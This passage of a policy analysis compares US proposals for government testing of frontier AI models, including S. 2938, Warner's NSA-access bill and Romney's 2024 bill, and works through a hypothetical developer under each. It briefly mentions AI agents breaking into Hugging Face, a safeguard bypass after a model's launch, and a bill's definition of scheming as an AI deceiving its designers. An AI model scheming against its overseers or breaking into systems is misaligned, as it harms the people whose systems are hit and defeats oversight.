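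The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* was much more detailed. Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators from both parties introduced it on December 19, 2024. It covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would have designed an evaluation, which FedScoop called a "take-home test". Each developer would have run it on its own model before deployment and submitted the results.

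The Under Secretary in charge of the office could then have opened a review lasting up to 90 days. Reviewers would have graded the developer's results against a standard rubric and decided whether its safeguards were sufficient. If they weren't, the Under Secretary could have prohibited deployment. The developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years.

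This power to block a release rested on tests that the developer had run. It is unclear whether the office could have tested the model itself. The developer had to supply any additional materials "as the Under Secretary considers necessary", and the Under Secretary might have asked for the weights. The developer could reasonably have argued that the bill described a review of its test results, and that a request for materials couldn't turn this review into a new round of testing. But it would have been making that argument to the official who decided whether it could sell its product.

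The bill required a developer to notify the office and submit its results, but not to wait for the review before releasing the model. Unless the Secretary required a wait by regulation, a company could have released a model the day after submitting its results. The Under Secretary could still have issued a prohibition up to three months later, but this would have been of little use if the company had already published the weights.

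The sponsors introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, presumably to set out their position for the next one. AGORA now lists it as defunct.

### What S. 2938 would make developers hand over

The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate nine months later has almost the opposite design. It gives the government much stronger access but no power to block a model over its test results. It covers anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill applies as soon as a company takes steps to start the training run.

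The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has no revenue or spending threshold. A lab that had spent $12 billion and earned almost nothing would have the same duties as Google, whereas the FRONTIER Act would put that lab in its lowest tier. A small company that substantially modified a very large open model would also have those duties and face the same minimum fine.

Each developer would have to participate in an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up. It would also have to give the Secretary of Energy, on request, the materials and information necessary to carry out the program. These may include:

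- the model's code
- the data used to train it
- the weights
- the "interface engine or other implementation", where the drafters may have meant the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model
- detailed information about the model's training and architecture

These items would let the department do far more than question a chatbot. With the weights and the software to run them, testers could run as many trials as their computers allowed and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. They could check the training data for, say, research on making viruses more transmissible. They could also check whether it included the test questions, which would make a good score meaningless.

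A developer could argue that some of this isn't "necessary". It might offer to let officials test the model on its own servers, which the Secretary could accept or refuse. But it would struggle to argue that weights are never necessary, because the bill names them. In the state laws, vague wording about access mostly helps the developer, which can withhold a document and wait to see if anyone sues. Under this bill, a developer that wrongly withheld something would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation and could not lawfully deploy the model in the meantime. The bill sets no maximum fine and no procedure for resolving disputes, so most companies would probably hand over what the Secretary asked for.

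### What the Energy Department would test

The program would collect data on how likely a model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The term includes loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, which the bill defines as deceiving the people who design or operate the system. It also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. It's hard to see how a red team could measure a model's effect on the labor market. A department that tried to test for everything on the list might also do the more urgent tests badly.

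The bill is more specific about how to test for misuse. The department's methods must match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) that it expects in the real world. Its red teams must have expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". Where feasible, the department must also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind" evaluations. The bill doesn't define "blind", but presumably the testers wouldn't know whose model they were testing.

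The bill meets the definition of compelled testing through the handover of model weights. Once the department has the weights, it can test the model without further help from the company, even if a court decided that the duty to "participate" meant very little. Because the bill says the program must "offer" testing, a developer could argue that it may decline the tests and still participate by supplying materials, but this would be a weak defense in practice.

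A more serious gap is that developers wouldn't have to tell the department when they had trained a new model. The Secretary could demand the weights of any covered model, but only if the Secretary knew it existed. Officials could ask every large developer each month for a list of its models, since that is surely information necessary to the program. If they didn't, a company could finish and release a model before the department had asked for anything.

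### No test to pass

The bill's clauses don't describe a program like drug approval, where a product stays off the market until regulators have looked at the evidence and found it safe enough. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives that impression by reporting that the bill would force developers to submit their models for government testing "before they can be made available to the marketplace".

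Section 4(b) forbids anyone to deploy a covered system unless "that person is in compliance with subsection (a)". Subsection (a) only requires developers to participate and to supply materials on request. It doesn't mention a result, a score or a safety standard. After testing, the department gives the developer a formal report on the risks, and it must also develop "recommended" containment and mitigation measures. A developer could release its model the day after receiving the report, even if the report found that the model gives useful advice on nerve agents.

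The bill also doesn't clearly require the developer to wait for the tests to finish before launching. The Secretary could argue that a company that launches halfway through an evaluation isn't participating. This seems a fair reading of the word, and the threat of a daily fine would make companies cautious about challenging it in court. But if participation does mean waiting, a slow or understaffed program could hold up a harmless model for months, because the bill sets no deadline for the department. The sponsors would then have created a licensing system without a time limit. If developers don't have to wait, the tests might often come too late. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that gives the department a fixed number of days to finish testing.

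The bill's lack of a pass mark makes more sense given its stated purpose, which is to provide Congress with empirical data for later regulation. The department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the program, the first plan would draw on about nine months of testing. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, so the licensing proposed in the 2023 framework might eventually return.

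In the meantime, officials who got an alarming test result would have to act under some other power. The Commerce Department might send an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. If the FRONTIER Act also passed, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order based on the government's own evidence.

### Models that never leave the building

The ban on deployment applies when a developer decides to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a model "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore use a new model internally indefinitely, even to write most of its code or help build the next model, without the ban applying.

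A developer might use this gap to argue that the model behind a chatbot sold through a website never leaves its custody, because the weights stay on its own servers. The ban would then apply only to open models and a few sales of weights. A court would probably reject that reading because it would give the phrase "otherwise provide access" almost no effect. On the more natural reading, giving a handful of outside partners access also counts as deployment, and giving outside safety testers access may count too.

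The duty to hand over materials is broader than the ban. It applies to developers from the start of training and has no exception for unreleased models, so the Secretary could demand the weights of a model that only the company's own engineers used. A developer that refused would face the $1 million minimum fine. Its best defense would be that an experimental model isn't "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". That argument might work for a pure research project, but less well for a model that helps staff make products for sale.

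The Energy Department would have better access to models used internally than any of the state laws gives. It could examine a company's internal model, whereas California's officials receive a company-written summary of risks from internal use. The department still couldn't order the company to stop using the model.

### Who looks after the weights?

S. 2938 has no rules for protecting what developers hand over. It doesn't specify where the department must store the weights, who may use them, whether other agencies may have a copy, or when the department must delete them. The program ends seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it, but the bill doesn't require the department to return or destroy the models it has collected by then.

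Supporters could reply that the testing is classified, that the department's laboratories already guard nuclear weapons designs, and that federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization. These are good answers to the worry that someone might leak the weights, though a collection of every American frontier model would attract highly skilled foreign hackers. But these safeguards don't address the worry that the government might use the weights for purposes other than testing, such as running a company's model for government research without paying the company.

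If artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise, the bill would require the program to draw up options for overseeing it, "including potential nationalization". The program would only propose options, and Congress would have to pass another law to nationalize anything. Still, a company might reasonably hesitate to give its weights, code and training data to the office that writes those options, with no promise of getting them back.

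### The arguments over S. 2938

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post by a close reader of federal bills, points out that S. 2938 doesn't give the department regulatory oversight of developers. But it calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme", because developers would have to provide information and face a penalty for refusing, and it predicts that the scheme would turn into active regulation. This is plausible, and the sponsors would be unlikely to deny it, since the bill requires the department to plan for permanent oversight. Whether the prediction counts as an objection depends on one's view of the regulation that would follow.

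The same post notes that the bill provides no new funding. Without new money, the department might have the weights of every frontier model but time to examine only two or three. It would need enough computing power to run the largest models in the world, and red teams as skilled as a hostile intelligence service, whose members could earn a great deal at the companies they would be testing. By comparison, Romney's bill authorized $50 million for an office that would mostly have reviewed tests run by others.

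The best argument for S. 2938 is that it would let Congress find out what models can do before deciding what to forbid. Critics of California's SB 1047 complained that nobody could yet define an unreasonable risk, but Hawley and Blumenthal's bill doesn't require a definition. It would make companies accept testing first and leave the standard for later, when there should be some evidence for it. The weakness is that seven years is a very long time in AI, and in that time the government might know that a model was dangerous but have no power under the bill to act.

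Testers with full access on the developer's own machines could gather most of this evidence without the department taking the weights. They would lose some independence, because the company could watch them work, but developers would have one less reason to oppose the bill.

### Warner's bill: weights to the NSA

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed narrower mandatory access on July 21, 2026. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require a company to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. The agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would get the weights and the software needed to run them. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Warner's package of proposals would create the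 first federal mandate for pre-release access to frontier models.

The 21 days of access before release are a minimum, so a company releasing a model on September 30 would have to provide access by September 9. This is a large improvement on Executive Order 14409, under which 30 days is the maximum and a developer can offer two. Access is also automatic, so the agency doesn't need to find out about a model and request it.

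Warner's definition depends on capability instead of computing power. It covers a model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. A new board at NIST would develop tests to decide which capabilities qualify. The board would include people from the security agencies and outside experts, some from AI companies. The definition would cover a small but dangerous model that the 10^26 threshold misses. As under Executive Order 14409, though, someone has to test the model first. Before release, that is most likely the developer, which might never contact the NSA if it wrongly decided its model was harmless.

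The bill would also give people outside the agency access to the model. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, could use a secure test-bed to test how an unreleased model affects their systems. Independent researchers could use it too, with limits on what they publish. This has clear defensive value, but it would also put a developer's unreleased product on a government system where other companies could try it.

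The bill makes access to models mandatory, but no clause requires the NSA to test every model it receives. The NSA would have to provide a place for tests and share relevant guidance based on them, but the company could ignore that guidance and release the model on day 22. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described the bill as requiring government testing, which is close to accurate.

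A company that did not hand over its model would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, or about $36.5 million a year, which a leading developer could treat as a cost of doing business. Before the fine applies, the Attorney General must give the company seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A company that released an open model without notice could never meet these terms, because it can't withdraw published weights. The bill also calculates the fine by the number of days a model is on sale without the NSA's guidance, but sets no deadline for the agency to provide it. A company that broke the rule and then handed over its model might therefore keep paying until the NSA provided its guidance.

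| | Romney's bill (2024) | S. 2938 (2025) | Warner's bill (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Models capable of seriously risky tasks |
| What the developer provides | Its test results, plus materials on request | Weights, code, data and other materials, on request | Weights and the software to run them |
| Timing | Before deployment | From the start of training | At least 21 days before release |
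| Tester | Developer, using the government's test | Energy Department | NSA center, infrastructure operators and researchers |
| Can officials block a model over its results? | Yes | No | No |
| Daily fine for withholding | Up to $1 million | At least $1 million | At least $100,000 |

No proposal in the table combines testing by the government itself with a power to act on the results. Romney's bill came closest, if its clause on additional materials is read broadly.

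Warner announced another, much narrower testing proposal the same day. According to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026), the SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process for testing whether models can generate sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented. Federal agencies couldn't buy systems that can. This rule would presumably have little effect on a company that doesn't sell to the government, but most frontier developers want federal contracts, so it might get many of them to cooperate without a fine.

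### The Senate talks and the question of who tests

By September 2026 the most promising negotiations were among John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The timing seemed good because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go.

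The senators published no text, so the bill's terms are known only from aides and lobbyists who spoke to reporters. Stan (2026) summarized the terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators hadn't agreed on how strong the blocking power should be or who would run the safety tests.

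Under one version, the Commerce Secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would give federal officials more access than SB 53 gives California officials, since they could ask follow-up questions, but the company would still choose and prepare the proof. Klobuchar said any agreement had to go further and make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

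The dispute over who tests models matters more because companies can go to court. If the Commerce Department blocks a model and the company sues, a department with only the company's own tests to rely on will probably lose unless the results are damning. A private assessor's report would help, though the company would have hired the assessor. If the department had its own results, it could defend its decision and would be more likely to make the right one. Without the power to test models, officials would either hesitate to block them or block them arbitrarily, depending on who was in charge.

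At one point the three senators were close to a proposal, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relayed a report by the political news outlet Punchbowl. Anthropic reportedly wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power". This secondhand account from unnamed sources is consistent with Anthropic's earlier call for a power to block models under clear statutory rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, Anthropic's own draft bill would in effect make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, and would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage was at stake.

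On September 16, a coalition of advocacy groups that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent evaluations of advanced models. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition argued that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". It also asked for models to be examined before companies deploy them, even internally, which none of the three bills in the table would guarantee. It did not ask that the government itself run the evaluations, so licensed private assessors might satisfy the request if they were independent enough.

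Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in mid-September to hold a vote on their own bill without waiting for the talks, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The day after that report, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the November elections as essentially gone. President Trump's opposition to regulation was an obstacle.

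The talks had stalled by the end of the month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that Cruz and Klobuchar had both confirmed the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to come in the "lame duck", the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. The same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass another AI safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. A single senator can block such a request by objecting, and Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

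### Cantwell's framework

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own framework on October 7. It sets out six principles for Congress and the executive branch to follow, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) focused on a federal role in testing.

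If that role included repeated testing, it would address a weakness in Warner's bill, which gives officials access to a model only once, shortly before release. After release, developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and adjust their safeguards, and users discover abilities that nobody tested for. The bypass that caused problems for Anthropic's Fable 5 became known only after launch. Repeated tests would catch more of these changes, but they would also cost more, and officials would need lasting access to each model instead of three weeks of access.

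To turn the framework into a bill, Cantwell would have to decide whether officials get the model's weights or only a login to use the model, what a developer must do about a bad result, and what happens if the developer refuses. As S. 2938 shows, a single word in such provisions can greatly change their effect.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

None of these proposals has become law. S. 2938 went to the Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it and appears not to have moved in more than 14 months. Warner's July bill, S. 5061, is before the same committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design*. The Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar group seems not to have introduced a bill, and Cantwell's proposal is a framework, not a bill.

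Congress could still pass legislation in the last weeks of the year, most likely by attaching it to a larger must-pass bill, but there is little sign that it will. When the new Congress convenes in early January 2027, every bill that hasn't become law will lapse, including S. 2938, S. 5061 and the FRONTIER Act. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text that week, but it will get a new number, need new cosponsors and go back to committee.

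## One model under every instrument: what each government would learn

The instruments are easiest to compare when they all apply to the same model. Suppose a company called Alder trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations on $500 million worth of computing power. Alder has earned $7 billion over three years, $4 billion of it in the last calendar year, and has spent $12 billion on AI development.

Training starts on February 1. Alder finishes its internal tests on September 1 and finds that the model greatly helps people carry out cyberattacks. It releases the model on October 1 but keeps the weights on its own servers. Thieves copy the weights on October 11.

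We treat every instrument as fully in force and assume that Alder has no separate testing agreement with CAISI. Alder would then be a large developer in California, New York and Illinois, and a very large one under the FRONTIER Act. Coverage under Executive Order 14409 and Warner's bill depends on official capability tests, but a model this good at hacking would probably qualify.

### Training begins

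Under Executive Order 14110, Alder would have to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, its security, and who holds the weights. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General would receive a redacted safety framework before training began and could ask for the full version.

If Alder rented its computers, the Attorney General could also get information from the company operating them. The California Legislature wanted operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operators would have to show the Attorney General records of these checks on request.

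State officials would learn almost nothing from the three signed state laws at this stage, not even that the run had started. Alder's framework would already be online, and its registrations in New York and Illinois wouldn't cover its models.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Alder's licensed assessor, the IVO, could ask about the run and describe it in its next report to the Commerce Department. Under Senate bill S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could request Alder's code and training data immediately. Alder might object that the bill covers only systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that no such system would exist until the run was a third complete. The Secretary would seem to have the better reading, because the bill's definition of a developer includes a company "taking steps to initiate a training run".

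Under Executive Order 14409, Alder could ask whether its model was likely to be covered but couldn't check for itself, because the benchmarks are classified. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public.

There isn't yet a finished model to test. The Commerce Secretary could halt the run under the FRONTIER Act, but would have trouble showing that a model this early in training poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop a run that Alder had started without a framework.

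### The internal tests finish

By September 1 Alder knows that its model is a powerful hacking tool. The state laws may not require it to tell anyone.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) and the New York and Illinois laws don't count a cyberattack toward catastrophic risk if a person closely directs it. An attack by criminals who used Alder's model to write their intrusion programs could therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. Expert-level help with a chemical weapon would count even if a person directed every step.

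The quarterly summaries that Alder sends the states also cover only risks from its own internal use of the model, not from what customers might do with it. Alder could therefore comply with all three laws and leave out its most important test result. Leaving it out would be harder if the tests showed that the model could break into networks by itself and if Alder's staff were already using the model.

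The FRONTIER Act's broader definition includes help in developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", if that help isn't publicly available. Alder's finding would probably count if the potential harm was large enough. But the House bill doesn't define a cyber weapon, so Alder could argue that a model that finds software flaws isn't helping to build one. The IVO could read the test records and form its own view. If it decided that the new ability undermined its earlier approval of Alder's safeguards, it would have to warn the Commerce Department within days.

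SB 1047 would cover precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. It would require Alder to record its tests, but not yet to send the Attorney General a statement about them. Executive Order 14110 would require Alder to report the result to the Commerce Department, because hacking was one of the order's listed topics, but the order set no deadline. Under BIS's proposed quarterly system, Alder's next notice would be due on October 15, four days after the theft.

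The Energy Department would be in the strongest position to test the model. Under S. 2938, it could request the weights on September 1 and run its own tests as soon as they arrived, but it couldn't stop the release based on the results. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could stop the model but would have no right to test it.

Until October 1, Alder could in practice opt out of the NSA's benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 by not offering access, because the model is on Alder's servers and the NSA can't benchmark a model it doesn't have. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers can't opt out of this benchmarking, even though the rest of the system is voluntary. This is true in the sense that Alder couldn't veto the NSA's decision to classify its model.

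### The release

Under Warner's bill, the NSA would have the weights by September 10 and could test the model, but couldn't stop the release. Under Executive Order 14409, officials would get only as much time as Alder chose to offer.

Under Romney's bill, the Under Secretary could prohibit the model after reviewing Alder's results on the government's test, but Alder wouldn't normally have to wait for the review. If Alder submitted its results on September 25, the review could last until December 24, more than two months after the theft.

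In California, New York and Illinois, Alder would publish a transparency report by October 1, and officials would read it at the same time as everyone else. Alder could leave out how the model helps human hackers, for the reason given above. SB 53 encourages fuller disclosure but doesn't require it. These laws wouldn't let officials test the model. Officials also couldn't block the release, unless Alder's own framework ruled it out and a court was willing to enforce that promise.

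SB 1047 would require Alder to decide whether the model posed an unreasonable risk. If Alder released it anyway, the Attorney General could sue, but might have little evidence at first. Alder's statement about the tests wouldn't be due until October 31, unless it had already deployed the model internally.

The FRONTIER Act would also require Alder to publish a report when it released the model. However, if Alder first gave the model to selected partners under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, it could postpone the public report as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary. Federal officials would then see the results before the public did, and could recommend an emergency order to the Commerce Secretary if the results were alarming enough.

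S. 2938 wouldn't block the release if Alder had cooperated with the Energy Department.

### Thieves copy the weights

Suppose Alder discovers the theft on October 11, and nobody has been hurt yet. Whoever has the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model to attack whatever they like.

Alder would not have to report this under SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* or Illinois's audit law, because all three count a theft of weights only if it injures someone. The National Law Review lists theft among the incidents that developers must report in New York, without mentioning injury, but it appears to describe text that lawmakers later replaced.

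If the thieves disabled a hospital's computers in December and a patient died, Alder would have to report the theft in all three states. But it would first need to discover that the thieves had used its model, which would be hard because they would be running it on their own machines. Property damage alone might never trigger a report. Even an attack that did $2 billion of damage wouldn't count if people had directed it.

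SB 53 has a second, broader definition of a critical safety incident, which includes theft that damages property. This definition appears only in the whistleblower section, where it helps determine which employees the law protects. A security engineer at Alder could probably tell the Attorney General about the theft if they reasonably believed it created a substantial danger of catastrophe. The Attorney General could then fine Alder up to $1 million if its poor security had broken a promise in its framework. Without such a tip, the state might never learn about the theft.

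Any theft of weights is reportable under the FRONTIER Act. Alder would have to tell the Under Secretary by October 14, and state attorneys general who had opted in would also get the report. If California's Attorney General had opted in, they would learn of the theft under the federal bill, which displaces much of SB 53, but not under SB 53 itself. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment of Alder.

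An emergency order would be less useful at this point. It would bind Alder, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, so the Commerce Secretary could take the model away from Alder's customers but not from the thieves. Doing so might make things worse if the customers were using the model to defend themselves.

SB 1047 would require Alder to report the theft if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and Alder's own tests would make that easy to show. The Attorney General would hear about the theft by October 14, possibly 17 days before receiving Alder's statement about what the model can do. SB 1047 would also require reasonable protection against sophisticated attackers. If Alder's failure to provide it led to the theft, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power, or $50 million.

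Neither S. 2938 nor Executive Order 14409 requires incident reports. But if the Energy Department already had the weights, it could still study what the thieves had taken, as the NSA could under Warner's bill. Under Executive Order 14110, the theft would arguably change Alder's answer about who possessed the weights, but the order set no deadline for reporting it.

### The same model from a smaller company

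Now suppose a different company, Birch, trains an identical model. Birch has earned $400 million over three years and has spent $1.2 billion on AI development. The model is just as good at hacking, and Birch presumably has less money to protect the weights.

Birch can't have earned more than $500 million in any of those years, so it isn't a large developer in any of the three states. Many of the duties disappear:

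- In all three states, Birch doesn't have to publish a safety framework, include risk assessments in its transparency report, or send officials summaries of risks from internal use.
- It doesn't have to register in New York or hire an auditor in Illinois.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, it doesn't need an IVO, and the Under Secretary can't order an extra assessment after the theft.

Birch must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents in the three states, but the fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the Illinois penalties the same way.

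The FRONTIER Act would still cover Birch fairly well. Birch's revenue and spending put it in the middle tier, so it would need a framework and an annual audit, and would have to report the theft. If it had spent $900 million instead of $1.2 billion, it would not need the framework or the audit either, though the Commerce Secretary could still issue an emergency order.

Birch's duties would not change under SB 1047, S. 2938, Executive Order 14110, or the Romney and Warner bills, because none of these depends on revenue. But a $50 million fine under SB 1047 would hurt Birch much more than Alder, since it is more than a third of Birch's average annual revenue.

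New York's original bill would also have covered Birch. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) gives the bill's threshold as $100 million in computing costs, and Birch spent five times that. Lawmakers exempted companies like Birch from most of the law when they switched to a revenue threshold.

A revenue threshold can also lag far behind a company's growth. The state laws count only the previous calendar year's revenue, so if Birch's sales started rising sharply in January and reached $2 billion by December, it would still count as small all year. The FRONTIER Act requires monthly recalculation and gives a company 90 days to comply after it enters a higher tier.

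Every state law signed so far assigns the most important duties based on revenue. The mandatory instruments that would treat Alder and Birch alike have been vetoed, revoked or rewritten, or have never passed.

### The instruments side by side

The numbers in the third column refer to the six levels of access, from published documents (1) to transfer of the weights (6).

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Highest level of access | Who tests | Timing | Sanction | Who sees the results |
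|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 2: developer's test results | Developer | Ongoing, with no deadline tied to release | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | Commerce Department |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | 3: hired auditor | Developer | Before training, after first use, and yearly | Up to 10%, then 30%, of computing cost, mainly if harm results | Attorney General on request; public with redactions |
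| SB 53 (California) | In force | 2: confidential summaries | Developer | At release and every three months | Up to $1 million | Public; state emergency office for internal-use summaries |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 2: confidential summaries | Developer | At release and every three months | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Public; state AI office for internal-use summaries |
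| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | 3: hired auditor | Developer | At release, every three months, and yearly audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Public and state officials, with redactions |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force, voluntary | 5: government tests, by consent | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to partners | None | Federal agencies; developer as appropriate |
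| White House accord | Signed, not binding | 3: hired auditor | Developer | Auditors due by December 31, 2026 | None | Company; further access unsettled |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | 4: licensed assessor | Developer and probably the assessor | At release and at least every six months | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Commerce Department; public with redactions |
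| Romney's bill | Defunct | 2: results of a government-designed test | Developer | Before release | Up to $1 million a day; prison for releasing a prohibited model | Commerce Department |
| S. 2938 | In Senate committee | 6: weights, code and data | Energy Department | On request, from the start of training | At least $1 million a day; no release | Energy Department and developer; Congress through a plan |
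| Warner's bill | In Senate committee | 6: weights | NSA, infrastructure operators and researchers | At least 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day | NSA; researchers may publish within limits |

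## Why most instruments stop short of compelled testing

Of the eleven instruments compared above, only S. 2938 and Warner's bill clearly provide for compelled testing, and Congress has passed neither. The other nine go no further than documents, audits, licensed assessors, or government tests that the developer can decline. The usual explanations are limited legal power, lack of capacity, the danger of storing model weights, immature science, politics, and most leading developers' existing agreement to some testing. Several of these can be true at once, but a good explanation should apply to many of the nine instruments and be consistent with the two bills that go further.

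### Legal power

No existing statute clearly gives the president a general power to test or license AI models. The two executive orders are consistent with this, since Biden's required reports and Trump's asked for consent.

Courts might have blocked an order that compelled testing. Mehra cites *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, on President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War, to show that courts don't automatically accept a president's view of his own powers. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court wanted a clear link between one of President Clinton's orders and the purposes of the statute it relied on. A president who used the Defense Production Act to send federal testers into AI companies would have to show how the testing helped supply the country's defense.

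But legal doubts don't fully explain why even the orders stop short of compelled testing. Mehra thinks Biden's reporting duty was unlawful, but also lists some orders that a president could lawfully issue under the Act. One would make developers evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defense networks. Biden didn't require companies to run any tests. And in June 2026 the Trump administration used a contested reading of export law to restrict Anthropic's models. It could have tried using the same law to get a model tested, for instance by making tests a condition of a license.

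The explanation doesn't work for bills, because Congress can create powers that the president lacks. Romney and his cosponsors would have let an official prohibit a model, a much greater power than testing one, but they still left the testing to the developer. State legislatures also have broad power to protect public safety.

There are three main constitutional objections to forced disclosure. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule on hotel guest registers because hotels could not have a neutral official review a demand before they faced a penalty. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Court held that trade secrets can be property. Model weights would surely qualify, though the Court found no taking where a company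 had submitted its data knowing how the government might use it. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court sided with a social media company that objected to telling California how it defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

These objections would probably shape a testing law rather than prevent one. S. 2938 looks vulnerable to the first because it has heavy fines and no procedure for disputes, but Congress could add a hearing. A clause on storage, use and deletion would help with the second. The speech objection is weaker against testing than against transparency reports, because a company that hands a model to a tester doesn't have to publish an opinion about it. California, New York and Illinois all chose transparency reports anyway, so fear of the First Amendment can't be why they avoided tests.

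### Money, staff and secrets

A right to test models is of little use to officials who can't test them properly, and CAISI is small. Congress gave its parent agency, NIST, $1.85 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). CAISI's share was $10 million, or about half of one percent. A loan from another federal fund raised its budget to about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The Institute estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees if CAISI spent nothing on computing power or support staff.

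The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two figures are consistent if only Transformer counted the loan, and both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI would need a similar amount, $84 million a year, to carry out everything in the administration's AI Action Plan that is assigned to it, and $26 million for a minimal version. The president's 2027 budget request for CAISI was $27 million.

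CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST now runs the office as acting director. CAISI also cannot offer senior researchers more than about $195,000, the top of the normal federal pay scale, without special authority.

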